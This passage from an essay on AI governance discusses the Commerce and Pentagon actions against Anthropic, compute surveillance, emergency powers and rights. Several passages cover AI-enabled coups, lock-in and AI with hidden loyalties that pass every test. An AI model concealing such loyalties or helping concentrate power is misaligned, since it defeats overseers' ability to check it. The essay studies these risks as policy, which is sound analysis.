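Appeals would also have been difficult. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Commerce Department's export decisions from the law under which companies normally challenge federal agencies. A company can appeal within the department, and can still argue in court that the department violated the Constitution. But the models were unavailable for only 19 days, and few lawsuits are resolved that quickly. OpenAI had even less to challenge, because it had agreed to a request.

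The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, describes how a president could exploit this. Officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner with early access to a new model before an election, and leave out the Democrats. They could also delay one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. Nobody has shown that either happened, and the think tank accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, published by the AI policy outlet Transformer, points out that Anthropic itself had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. Transformer objected to the method, calling it the worst version of a licence, arbitrary and imposed after release.

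### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Anthropic was already suing another part of the government. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, under terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes what followed.

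At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could let someone spy on or sabotage the government's systems. Or he might declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that no American company had received this designation before.

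The formal notice arrived on March 4. Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because the department had relied on two different statutes. In its appeal brief, Anthropic says it did not receive the determination behind the notice until March 19, ten days after it sued.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation on March 26 and ruled it unlawful on August 27. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The memo relied heavily on the claim that Anthropic had a back door into Claude after delivery, which the government had since dropped. Its remaining reason was a lack of "trust" in a company that had criticised the department in the press. Lin also noted that officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a danger. She held that the government had retaliated against the company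 for its speech, denied it due process before penalising it, and exceeded its authority under the statute.

Anthropic lost its other case, in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit). In April the court refused to suspend the second designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that the department had sufficient grounds to see Claude as a security risk, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that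 the ruling supports the limits on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it in Pentagon work.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he did not give the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in late November. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's August ruling as well.

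The Pentagon has a serious argument about who should control military technology. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, says Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over its lawful military uses. Voters can also remove a president, but not a chief executive. Lin agreed that the department may choose another supplier, but she objected to the much wider penalties it imposed on Anthropic for refusing.

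Rights advocates sided with Anthropic. The free speech group FIRE, EFF and the Cato Institute supported it in San Francisco (FIRE, EFF and others, 2026, *Brief of Amici Curiae*), and the ACLU and CDT backed its request for early relief in Washington (ACLU and CDT, 2026, *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae*). The restrictions Anthropic defended are also close to what catastrophic-risk advocates want, because they would keep a government from using AI to watch its citizens or replace its soldiers. But they existed only in a contract, and Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used Claude.

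### Would a statute have been better?

In both disputes, officials had wide discretion and were quarreling with the company they restricted. The lawsuit over the Pentagon's designation forced the government to produce its reasons, so a judge could compare them with what officials had said and done. Nobody has tested the reasons for the June withdrawal in this way. Commerce officials may have acted on a real danger, but their secrecy prevents outsiders from telling whether the restriction was justified or vindictive.

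Neither dispute is much evidence against a licence that Congress creates with published standards, deadlines and an appeal. The Commerce Department was stretching an export law, and the Pentagon was using procurement laws. Critics of the June action often want such a statute. The Center for American Progress would let a president temporarily restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override.

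The Pentagon case gives a reason to doubt that an appeal would be enough. Congress had written a procedure for designating suppliers, with notice, a chance to respond and court review. But the law that the D.C. Circuit considered lets an agency act first in urgent national security cases. Hegseth did so, and two of the three judges accepted it. Anthropic did not receive the department's decision on whether to reconsider until around June 4, three months after the designation. Officials would often cite national security when refusing an AI licence too, and if courts defer to them, the developer will in practice have to prove that its model is safe. Anthropic could afford to litigate for nine months, but a small developer probably could not.

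Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to rehear Anthropic’s case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

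## Surveillance, emergency powers and rights outweighed by catastrophe

Licensing officials decide what a few companies may release. But a government that wanted to rule out every catastrophe might need to know what everyone was doing, and many rights advocates fear that the case for prevention leads to surveillance on that scale.

### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

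Nuclear weapons were a "grey ball", a technology that is harmful but does not destroy civilization, because a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could have made one from a battery, some metal and a sheet of glass. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long or removed the materials from every home. Some people would have used the weapon out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened, and many cities would have been destroyed.

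Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

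If one person in a million had such motives, there would be about 8,000 of them in the world. Punishment would not deter them, so the police would have to catch every one before they acted. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" fitted with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch a drone or a police unit. The software blurs intimate body parts, and other people and AI systems monitor the officers. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to $140 per person a year, the system would take less than 1 percent of world output.

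Even very accurate software for detecting plotters would mostly raise false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag 8 million innocent people to find 8,000 real plotters. Officers could clear most of the innocent people, but only by looking into the lives of a thousand of them for each plotter. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

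### Caveats and a standby switch

Bostrom leaves open whether this system should be built, though his critics sometimes write as if he wanted to build it. He says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If it is true, that is a reason for more surveillance, but he does not say whether other reasons outweigh it. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might lock it in by never allowing anyone to try an alternative. In practice he would start with smaller measures, such as tracking dangerous biological materials and checking the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories.

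Bostrom argues that a government could build a surveillance system early and leave it mostly switched off, because the system would take years to build and a new weapon might give only hours or days of warning. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system can operate, and thinks the remaining risk might be worth accepting. People who worry about AI-enabled coups have reason to be reluctant to agree, because a plotter who took over the government would inherit a finished system for finding opponents and would only have to get around the parties whose consent was required.

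Whether the hypothesis justifies watching everyone also depends on who could build the dangerous technology. Bostrom proposes universal surveillance for the case in which almost anyone can cause mass destruction. He treats separately the case in which a few powerful actors have strong incentives to cause it, such as two states that could each win a nuclear war by striking first. He says stronger domestic surveillance might make this second problem worse because it adds to the powers of the states concerned. Lock-in is a danger of the second kind, since it comes from governments, large companies or their AI systems. The fear of lock-in is therefore a reason to oppose mass surveillance.

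### What monitoring AI chips would collect

The preventive surveillance that catastrophic-risk advocates propose is mostly of computing power. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, which are expensive and hard to hide. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) estimates that high-end AI chips for data centres made up about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022. A training run large enough to come under the US reporting rules of the time would have cost at least $100 million at cloud prices, so the rules did not affect people with laptops, or even most universities.

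Cloud companies already record much of what a regulator would want. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists which chips a customer uses, for how long, how they are connected, and how much power and bandwidth they consume. A know-your-customer rule would add the identity of anyone who rents a large amount of computing power. These records mostly describe businesses, and they are incomplete. For example, a regulator cannot tell AI training from a climate simulation by power consumption alone.

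A government that wanted certainty would need closer monitoring, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out what that might require. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects AI far more capable than humans to cause extinction unless researchers first learn how to align it. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already used about four times that many. Runs above 10²² would need approval. Anyone with more than 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras, require operators to declare their computations, and check some of those computations by rerunning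 them.

The treaty would restrict people as well as machines. It bans some AI research because better algorithms would allow developers to train stronger models with fewer chips. To enforce the ban, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. States could also choose to monitor people who design and make chips. The relevant companies employ about a million people, though only a small part of them do the core technical work.

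*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance. Three use devices in or near the chips, and the others use whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. The device-based methods still need a lot of research, whereas a whistleblower programme could start soon. Better lie detectors might make interviews more useful, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them. A treaty signed soon would therefore rely heavily on the methods that intrude most on individuals.

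Narayanan and Kapoor cite the falling cost of training as an argument against licensing. It could also extend surveillance from data centres to individuals. If the computation needed keeps falling threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a limit of 16 chips would have to drop below a single chip within three years to give the same assurance. Ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and say it would be morally undesirable to try. This is one of their reasons for restricting research instead, which would mean monitoring several thousand researchers.

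Monitoring how people use finished models raises another privacy problem. Usage records might include someone's questions about a divorce or an illness, whereas a record that a company trained a model for three months reveals the company's business. Monitoring under the draft treaty would mainly check whether chips are training a model or running one, which doesn't require reading conversations. But Scher and colleagues concede that once a model is dangerous to run, governments would need more invasive controls. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that states that distrust chip monitoring may demand full visibility into every computation, or make each other switch the chips off.

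The Chip Security Act, a smaller proposal introduced in the US Congress in 2025, has already raised this question. It would require checks on where exported AI chips are. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says that companies would hold the location data and alert the authorities only if they had credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it. An industry group objected in Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that a later version of the bill raised the possibility of "workload verification methods", which could mean reporting to the government on the tasks that customers run. The group represents companies that want to sell chips abroad, but its point is sound, because reporting customers' tasks is very different from reporting a chip's location.

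According to an essay in New Humanist, the investor Peter Thiel derided *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* as a blueprint for totalitarianism that could monitor every keystroke on every computer, but the proposal leaves out consumer hardware. Inspecting a limited number of data centres would be closer to what the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does when it stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. The paper does warn that controls on chips could "entrench authoritarian regimes". Even without reading anyone's messages, whoever can remotely disable chips controls something that hospitals, newspapers and opposition parties may depend on.

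### Japanese Americans in 1942

On February 19, 1942, ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt signed an order that let the army exclude anyone from parts of the country. Officials feared that people of Japanese ancestry on the West Coast would spy, sabotage factories or help an invasion. General John DeWitt, the army commander there, could cite no act of sabotage, but he argued that the absence of sabotage was itself a "disturbing and confirming indication" that it would come.

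The army removed nearly 120,000 people, two-thirds of them American citizens, from their homes, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Justice for Japanese-Americans*. Most spent years in camps. Hawaii, which Japan had attacked, had more residents of Japanese ancestry, but the authorities there detained fewer than 2,000, and the rest committed no sabotage.

DeWitt's theory could not be disproved, because he would have taken either sabotage or its absence as confirmation. The fear that an AI has hidden loyalties is similarly hard to disprove, since the AI could pass every test and still have them. Engineers can at least examine a model's internal workings, and requiring a company to allow this does not send anyone to a camp. But an official who treated a passed test as evidence of concealment would be repeating DeWitt's mistake.

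The courts were open throughout but did not help most of the detainees. The Supreme Court upheld a curfew on Japanese Americans in *Hirabayashi v. United States* (1943) and their exclusion from the coast in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944). In *Korematsu*, government lawyers did not tell the justices that other agencies had contradicted DeWitt's claims about people signalling to enemy ships. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in dissent that the principle the Court had approved "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any official with a plausible claim of urgent need.

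The exclusion also continued after the War Department recognised, by early 1943, that military necessity could not justify keeping loyal people away from the coast. The secretary of war waited until May 1944 to recommend ending it, and Roosevelt acted only after winning the November election.

Digital History's *Personal Justice Denied* records that Congress created a commission in 1980 to review the wartime detention of Japanese Americans and recommend remedies. The commission found no documented act of espionage or sabotage that would have justified the detention. Through the Civil Liberties Act of 1988, Congress apologised and gave each survivor $20,000. According to *Redress for Japanese Americans Under the Civil Liberties Act of 1988*, when President Reagan signed the act, the government expected to pay about 65,000 people, half the number it had detained. It eventually paid about 82,000,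 and the rest of those detained had died without a remedy.

Rights advocates are right that a government afraid of catastrophe may punish people for who they are, and that judges may allow it. The case also shows how little redress can do 46 years later. A rule made in advance might have protected people better. Congress adopted such a rule in 1971, forbidding the government to detain any citizen without an act of Congress.

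### The phone-records programme

Within weeks of the September 11 attacks in 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. From 2006 a secret court authorised the programme under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, an anti-terrorism law. The court renewed its order about every ninety days, according to *PCLOB on NSA metadata collection* (2014), a blog post that quotes the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog.

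The NSA collected records about everyone but had rules for searching them. One of 22 designated officials first had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that a number was associated with terrorism, according to Intelligence Community News' *Privacy Board releases its 234-page report, with a dozen specific recommendations*. Analysts could then examine that number's contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and the contacts of that second group. If each number had 75 new contacts, a single search would reach more than 420,000 numbers. The agency stored the records for five years, and the privacy board thought that storing them was itself a threat to privacy (quoted in Turley, 2014).

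The government acknowledged the programme only after Edward Snowden leaked one of the court's orders in June 2013. Officials said in its defence that NSA surveillance had disrupted dozens of plots. The board, which had access to classified briefings, reported in January 2014 that it had "not identified a single instance" in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. beSpacific's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Issues Report* quotes this finding and the board's conclusion that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. The records had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to Somali militants, but he was not planning an attack and the FBI might have found him anyway.

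Two of the five board members disagreed with the recommendation to end the programme. They argued that judging it by past successes undervalues a tool meant for rare emergencies, and that it can help to know that a foreign plot has no American contacts. Their argument has some force, since a smoke alarm that has never gone off may still be worth having. But the same reasoning could justify almost any surveillance forever, so the government should have to say beforehand what result would count as failure.

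A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the NSA's bulk collection of phone records was unlawful. Congress banned the practice the next month, and the NSA stopped at the end of November. It then had to request narrower sets of records from phone companies. By 2019 it had abandoned that system too, after technical problems led it to receive records it had no right to hold.

Monitoring data centres would start from a short list of known sites, whereas the NSA's phone-records programme searched everybody's records to find a few suspects. Inspectors would also ask a narrower question, such as whether a company had trained a model above the legal limit. But the NSA programme ran for almost twelve years before outsiders could properly test the claims about its usefulness, and a secret programme to monitor chips could escape scrutiny for just as long.

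### How often emergency powers last

Internment and the phone-records programme are famous because they went wrong, so they can't show how often emergency measures go wrong. *Autocratization by Decree* (Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney, 2021) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If 4 in 100 democracies eroded in an ordinary year, 7 in 100 would erode in a year under an emergency. Most would survive, and the emergency may not have caused every decline, because governments tend to declare one when a country is already in trouble.

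In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers*, Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt (2022) found that natural disasters of similar severity kill more people where the constitution gives the government more advantages in an emergency. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use the disaster as a pretext to gain power. They also found that rights suffer more where declaring an emergency is easier. Their study doesn't give a simple rate of abuse, which would require agreement about which measures were excessive.

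Formal time limits often fail to end emergencies. In the United States, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but every president since Jimmy Carter has renewed the one Carter declared over Iran in November 1979. France ended its state of emergency in November 2017, two years after the Paris attacks, but parliament first wrote some of the emergency powers into ordinary law.

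An emergency over AI could last even longer than a war, because the danger would remain for as long as people knew how to build the technology. Scher and colleagues expect their restrictions to last potentially for decades, and leave the exact conditions for lifting them open to debate. The New Humanist essay warns that in a future panic, AI experts could dismiss judicial review and expiry clauses as luxuries because "extinction has no appeals process". Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse their proposals, but think a race to build superintelligence carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule, since it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the technology. That comparison is fair if the race would otherwise succeed, but it doesn't justify making the restrictions harder to review than necessary.

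### The arithmetic of vast futures

Some rights advocates object more to the moral reasoning behind particular powers than to the powers themselves. Access Now accuses even moderate groups concerned with long-term AI risks of taking a "radically utilitarian" approach that conflicts with human rights. Loi and colleagues, writing for AlgorithmWatch, explain that the conflict arises because even a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe, multiplied by a virtually infinite number of future people, will outweigh anything that affects only the present, including people's rights.

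Bostrom supplied some striking figures in an earlier paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He estimated that at least 10¹⁶ people, or ten million billion, could live on Earth in the future. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives on average:

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

Suppose a government wanted to intern 120,000 innocent people to prevent extinction. Even if each internment counted as a life lost, which overstates the harm, the policy would be worthwhile on this arithmetic if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 83 billion. Because nobody could measure an effect that small, nobody could show that the policy had failed.

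Many advocates of reducing catastrophic risk reply that their argument doesn't depend on tiny probabilities or on counting future people. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent. With 8 billion people alive, that is 800 million expected deaths, not counting future people. New Humanist cites a 2023 survey of AI experts whose median estimate was a 5 percent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment within a century if superintelligence arrives. It also cites Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity well below 1 percent.

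Loi and colleagues object that such figures are only opinions, because experts have no record of superintelligent AIs comparable to the record of a coin's past tosses. They are right that the estimates cannot support precise calculations, but a danger that many informed people put at 5 or 10 percent is still worth substantial effort to prevent.

The reply rebuts the charge of speculation but not the objection about rights, because a pure calculation of lives can override rights even if it counts only people alive today. Such a calculation would justify interning 120,000 of them if that cut the risk of extinction by one in 67,000.

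Some longtermists, who think improving the far future is a leading moral priority, do not judge actions solely by calculating their consequences. William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that calculations justifying harm for the sake of good consequences are almost never correct in practice, and that such harm may be wrong even when they are correct. Loi and colleagues doubt that longtermists can fully accommodate rights in this way. In their view, longtermist theory still treats people as containers of value rather than as ends in themselves, as rights require.

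### Minimising violations and never committing one

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished two ways of treating rights, which clarifies this dispute. A government might aim to minimise the total number of rights violations, or it might treat rights as *side constraints*, which limit what it may do in pursuit of any goal, including that one. In Nozick's example, a mob enraged by a crime is killing and burning, and an official could calm it by punishing someone the official knows to be innocent. An official who wants to minimise violations should punish that person, because one violation would prevent many, but side constraints forbid this, so an official who respects them must find another way to stop the mob.

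Advocates of preventing lock-in need the first view only to defend safeguards that violate someone's rights. That view supports such safeguards because a permanent dictatorship would violate the rights of everyone born under it, so almost any violation that prevented it would reduce the total. Splitting command of military AI among several officers doesn't violate anyone's rights, because no officer has a right to sole command. Nor does a law that forbids the government to run its police force entirely with AI.

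Requiring an AI company to admit auditors is harder to justify under Nozick's theory, which gives property owners very strong rights. But he allowed a state to ban activities that put other people at serious risk, if it compensated those whom the ban disadvantaged. Most rights advocates, who already support regulating companies, would not ask for compensation. Only the harshest measures, such as detaining researchers or monitoring everyone's conversations, clearly depend on the idea that a government may violate some people's rights to protect more of them.

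Advocates can also describe lock-in as a threat to rights. Henry Shue argued in *Basic Rights* (1980) that some rights are basic because people cannot enjoy any others without them. Access to a court that the government obeys is a good candidate, because without it the disabled woman in the earlier example keeps her benefit only as long as the leader allows it. Human rights law already gives such courts special protection. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets states suspend some rights in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. But the UN committee that interprets it said in 2001 that even then, states may not take away a detainee's right to have a court decide whether the detention is lawful.

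This framing makes the argument for prevention much easier for rights advocates to accept. It also limits what catastrophic-risk advocates can demand, because a government cannot coherently defend the courts by placing its own preventive powers beyond their reach. The argument's weakness is that governments have always found it easy to describe their enemies as a threat to the constitution, and officials in 1942 also believed they were defending a democracy.

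Rights advocates accept that some rights can be outweighed. Just Security's essayists agree that a government may restrict rights if the restriction has a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate. Deciding what is proportionate involves weighing the restriction against the danger, so a bigger danger can justify a bigger restriction on, for example, privacy. However, human rights law makes a few rights absolute, such as the right not to be tortured.

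### Where to set a threshold

*Threshold deontology* holds that a government must not violate certain rights, even to produce better results, unless doing so would prevent a sufficiently great harm. The legal philosopher Michael Moore defends a version of this view. Nozick raised the possibility that rights may be violated to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", but hoped largely to set the question aside.

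Many people believe that individual rights can be outweighed once the harm at stake passes some threshold. They would refuse to imprison one innocent person to prevent two deaths, but might agree if it would save a city. It is hard to say where the threshold lies. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander objects that any exact figure seems arbitrary. If the threshold were 1,000 deaths, a government could not violate an innocent person's rights to save 999 people, but could do so to save 1,000. A defender can answer that a threshold can exist without being exact, just as children become adults even though nobody can name the exact day it happens. Lawmakers still set an age of adulthood, which is useful even if it is somewhat arbitrary.

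Catastrophic risk also raises the problems of whose lives to count and how to treat probabilities. One version of the threshold requires the benefit to exceed the harm by some large multiple. The table shows how much a policy of interning 120,000 people would have to reduce the risk of extinction to be justified under this version, again counting each person as a life lost.

| Lives counted | If the benefit must match the harm | If the benefit must be 1,000 times the harm |
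|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people alive today | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 67 |
| 10¹⁶ future people | 1 in 83 billion | 1 in 83 million |

If the threshold counts only people alive today, the government must show that the policy cuts the risk by about 1.5 percentage points, a substantial claim that critics could challenge. If all possible future people count, even a thousandfold threshold provides almost no protection. To preserve rights under longtermism, a threshold deontologist therefore has to either limit how much future people count when a government proposes to violate someone's rights, or require good evidence that the catastrophe is likely and the measure would work. The second option is a problem for those who advocate action against catastrophic risks, because good evidence of a secret plot may arrive only after the plot has succeeded.

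Lock-in is even harder to place on such a scale, since it might kill nobody. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The judges held that the state may not treat innocent passengers as mere objects, however many others it would save. But they did not decide whether the answer would be different for an attack aimed at destroying the state and its legal order, because the law did not cover such attacks.

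## Tests for a justified preventive safeguard

Most proposed AI safeguards would restrict a company's business or a government's choice of tools, and few would require a government to sacrifice innocent people. Courts already use the *proportionality test* to judge restrictions of the milder kind.

Lord Reed, a British judge, set out a test for proportionality in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013). In 2009 the Treasury had barred British financial firms from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, because it feared that the bank's services could help Iran develop nuclear weapons. Under the test, a court asks whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting a right, whether the measure would serve that aim, whether a less intrusive measure would do, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm to the people affected. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons was plainly a legitimate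 aim, but the bank won because other Iranian banks posed the same risk and the Treasury could not justify singling out this one. The Treasury had also given the bank no chance to respond beforehand.

The test can therefore deal with catastrophic dangers, but it was not designed for harms that would disable the courts themselves. Curl and Rozenshtein add some considerations that matter more for AI. A harm may arrive too fast for a court to act, as when a cyberattack hits a power grid. Prevention costs developers money first, whereas waiting leaves victims to bear the harm and then pay for a lawsuit. Enforcing a restriction may also require concentrating power. Together with the concerns of both camps, this suggests six questions:

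1. Would the harm disable later correction, or is it only large? Courts and voters could respond to a blackout that killed thousands of people, but not to a ruler whose AI police ignored them.
2. Is there a specified mechanism with evidence? Advocates should be able to describe each step that leads to the harm and say which steps somebody has observed.
3. Would acting later be too late?
4. Is there a less restrictive measure that would work about as well?
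5. Can the safeguard be reviewed and ended?
6. Does it concentrate the power it is meant to limit?

A government still has to weigh the answers against each other. A cheap measure can go ahead on weaker evidence than an expensive one. But a safeguard against lock-in could itself cause lock-in if nobody can end the safeguard and it puts one official in charge of AI.

The table applies the questions to six measures.

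| Measure | Would the harm disable correction? | Mechanism and evidence | Would later be too late? | Less restrictive option | Can it be reviewed and ended? | Does it concentrate power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI that refuses unlawful orders | Yes | Clear mechanism, indirect evidence | Yes, once AI has replaced officials | None obvious | Yes | Only if one body defines the law |
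| Several suppliers of government AI | Yes | Clear mechanism, indirect evidence | Probably | None obvious | Yes | No |
| Disclosure and whistleblower protection | Sometimes | Strong | Sometimes | None obvious | Yes | No |
| Government review before release | Sometimes | Good for hacking, weak for lock-in | Yes, for models anyone can download | Disclosure and outside audits | Barely, under current US practice | Somewhat |
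| Licence with notice, deadlines and appeal | Sometimes | Good for hacking, weak for lock-in | Yes, for models anyone can download | Disclosure and outside audits | Yes | Somewhat |
| Halt to frontier training | Yes, if the worst fears are right | Disputed | Disputed | Limits on particular research | Only with a stated end condition | Heavily |

### AI officials that refuse unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems working for a government should refuse to break important laws, such as the constitution and the main criminal laws, whoever orders them to. It calls a system without this restraint an "AI henchman". A henchman obeys the law only when breaking it would probably get its boss into trouble, so a judge's order affects it only as far as the boss fears punishment. A law-following system would treat the judge's order as binding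 in itself.

One of their examples shows how replacing an official with AI could remove a remedy even if nobody is planning a coup. A prisoner needs medicine every day for a month to avoid permanent damage to their eyesight. After the prisoner is rude to a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note that stops the medicine. The prisoner could sue a human warden under federal civil rights law, and the state would probably pay the damages. But an AI warden is not a "person" under that law, and the medical staff would not be liable because the AI deceived them. In states that are immune from such lawsuits, the prisoner would get nothing.

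O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the government test AI systems before giving them sensitive jobs, and use only those that follow the law reliably enough. They are less sure what to require of private companies. The law would also have to change, because today it imposes duties on people and organisations but not on software. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* compares telling AI to follow the law today to telling cows to follow it. It proposes giving AI systems legal duties without necessarily giving them rights.

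This proposal does well on the six questions. It protects courts' ability to correct everything else, and adopting it after a leader had replaced the police with henchmen would be too late. The evidence is indirect, since no leader has attempted a coup with AI, but human refusals have stopped coups before. Keeping AI out of government altogether would be harsher. O'Keefe and colleagues think it would deprive citizens of better services and might leave officials unable to oversee companies whose AI is too capable for humans to check.

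The main weakness is that nobody can yet make AI reliably follow any set of rules. Suppose a system refuses an unlawful order 95 percent of the time, and a leader can keep rephrasing the order. If each attempt is independent, the system will more likely than not obey within 14 attempts. A refusal therefore protects people only if someone outside the chain of command hears about it. Human officials sometimes leak secrets, which is how the public learned of the Pentagon Papers and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, expect that AI officials would keep such secrets by default, and ask whether engineers could design them to alert Congress automatically.

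### Who decides what is lawful

Human soldiers already face this problem. Ghiotto (2025) argues that the military should be the final check on a president who orders a coup or the killing of a rival, because soldiers must disobey unlawful orders. But he points out that this check works only if the orders are unlawful. Soldiers must also recognise them as unlawful, and American military law presumes that orders are lawful.

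An AI system could accept the government's own view of the law, but in the United States it would then take that view from the person it was supposed to restrain. Under Executive Order 14215 (2025), the president and the attorney general "shall provide authoritative interpretations of law for the executive branch". Independent-minded lawyers inside the government might help, but the president can remove them. In the same month as the order, the administration fired three judge advocates general, the senior lawyers of the armed forces, according to Executive Functions' *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch*.

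AI could instead reason about the law for itself, but O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing for AI to predict what a court would decide. The AI would have to ignore the chance of bribing the judge, hiding evidence or getting a presidential pardon, since none of these makes an act lawful.

But many government actions never reach a court. From September 2025, US forces killed people on boats that the administration said were smuggling drugs. The Justice Department advised that the strikes were lawful, but many experts on the law of war thought they were not. An AI system asked to carry out such a strike would have no clear ruling to predict.

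No single authority is good enough for every decision. AI could follow the agency's lawyers on routine matters, where a court can correct mistakes. For a short list of grave acts, such as using force against citizens or arresting judges and legislators, it could refuse unless it was confident that a court would approve. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a similar idea from *AI 2027*, a forecast of how AI might develop. *AI 2027* suggests that military AI could stay out of an ambiguous constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers, which works only if the army still has enough of them.

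### When a court and the executive disagree

The US executive branch claims an "independent constitutional obligation to interpret and apply the Constitution" (quoted in Clarke and Epps, 2025, *The Practice of Executive Constitutionalism*). Legal scholars disagree about how far this authority extends when the courts take a different view.

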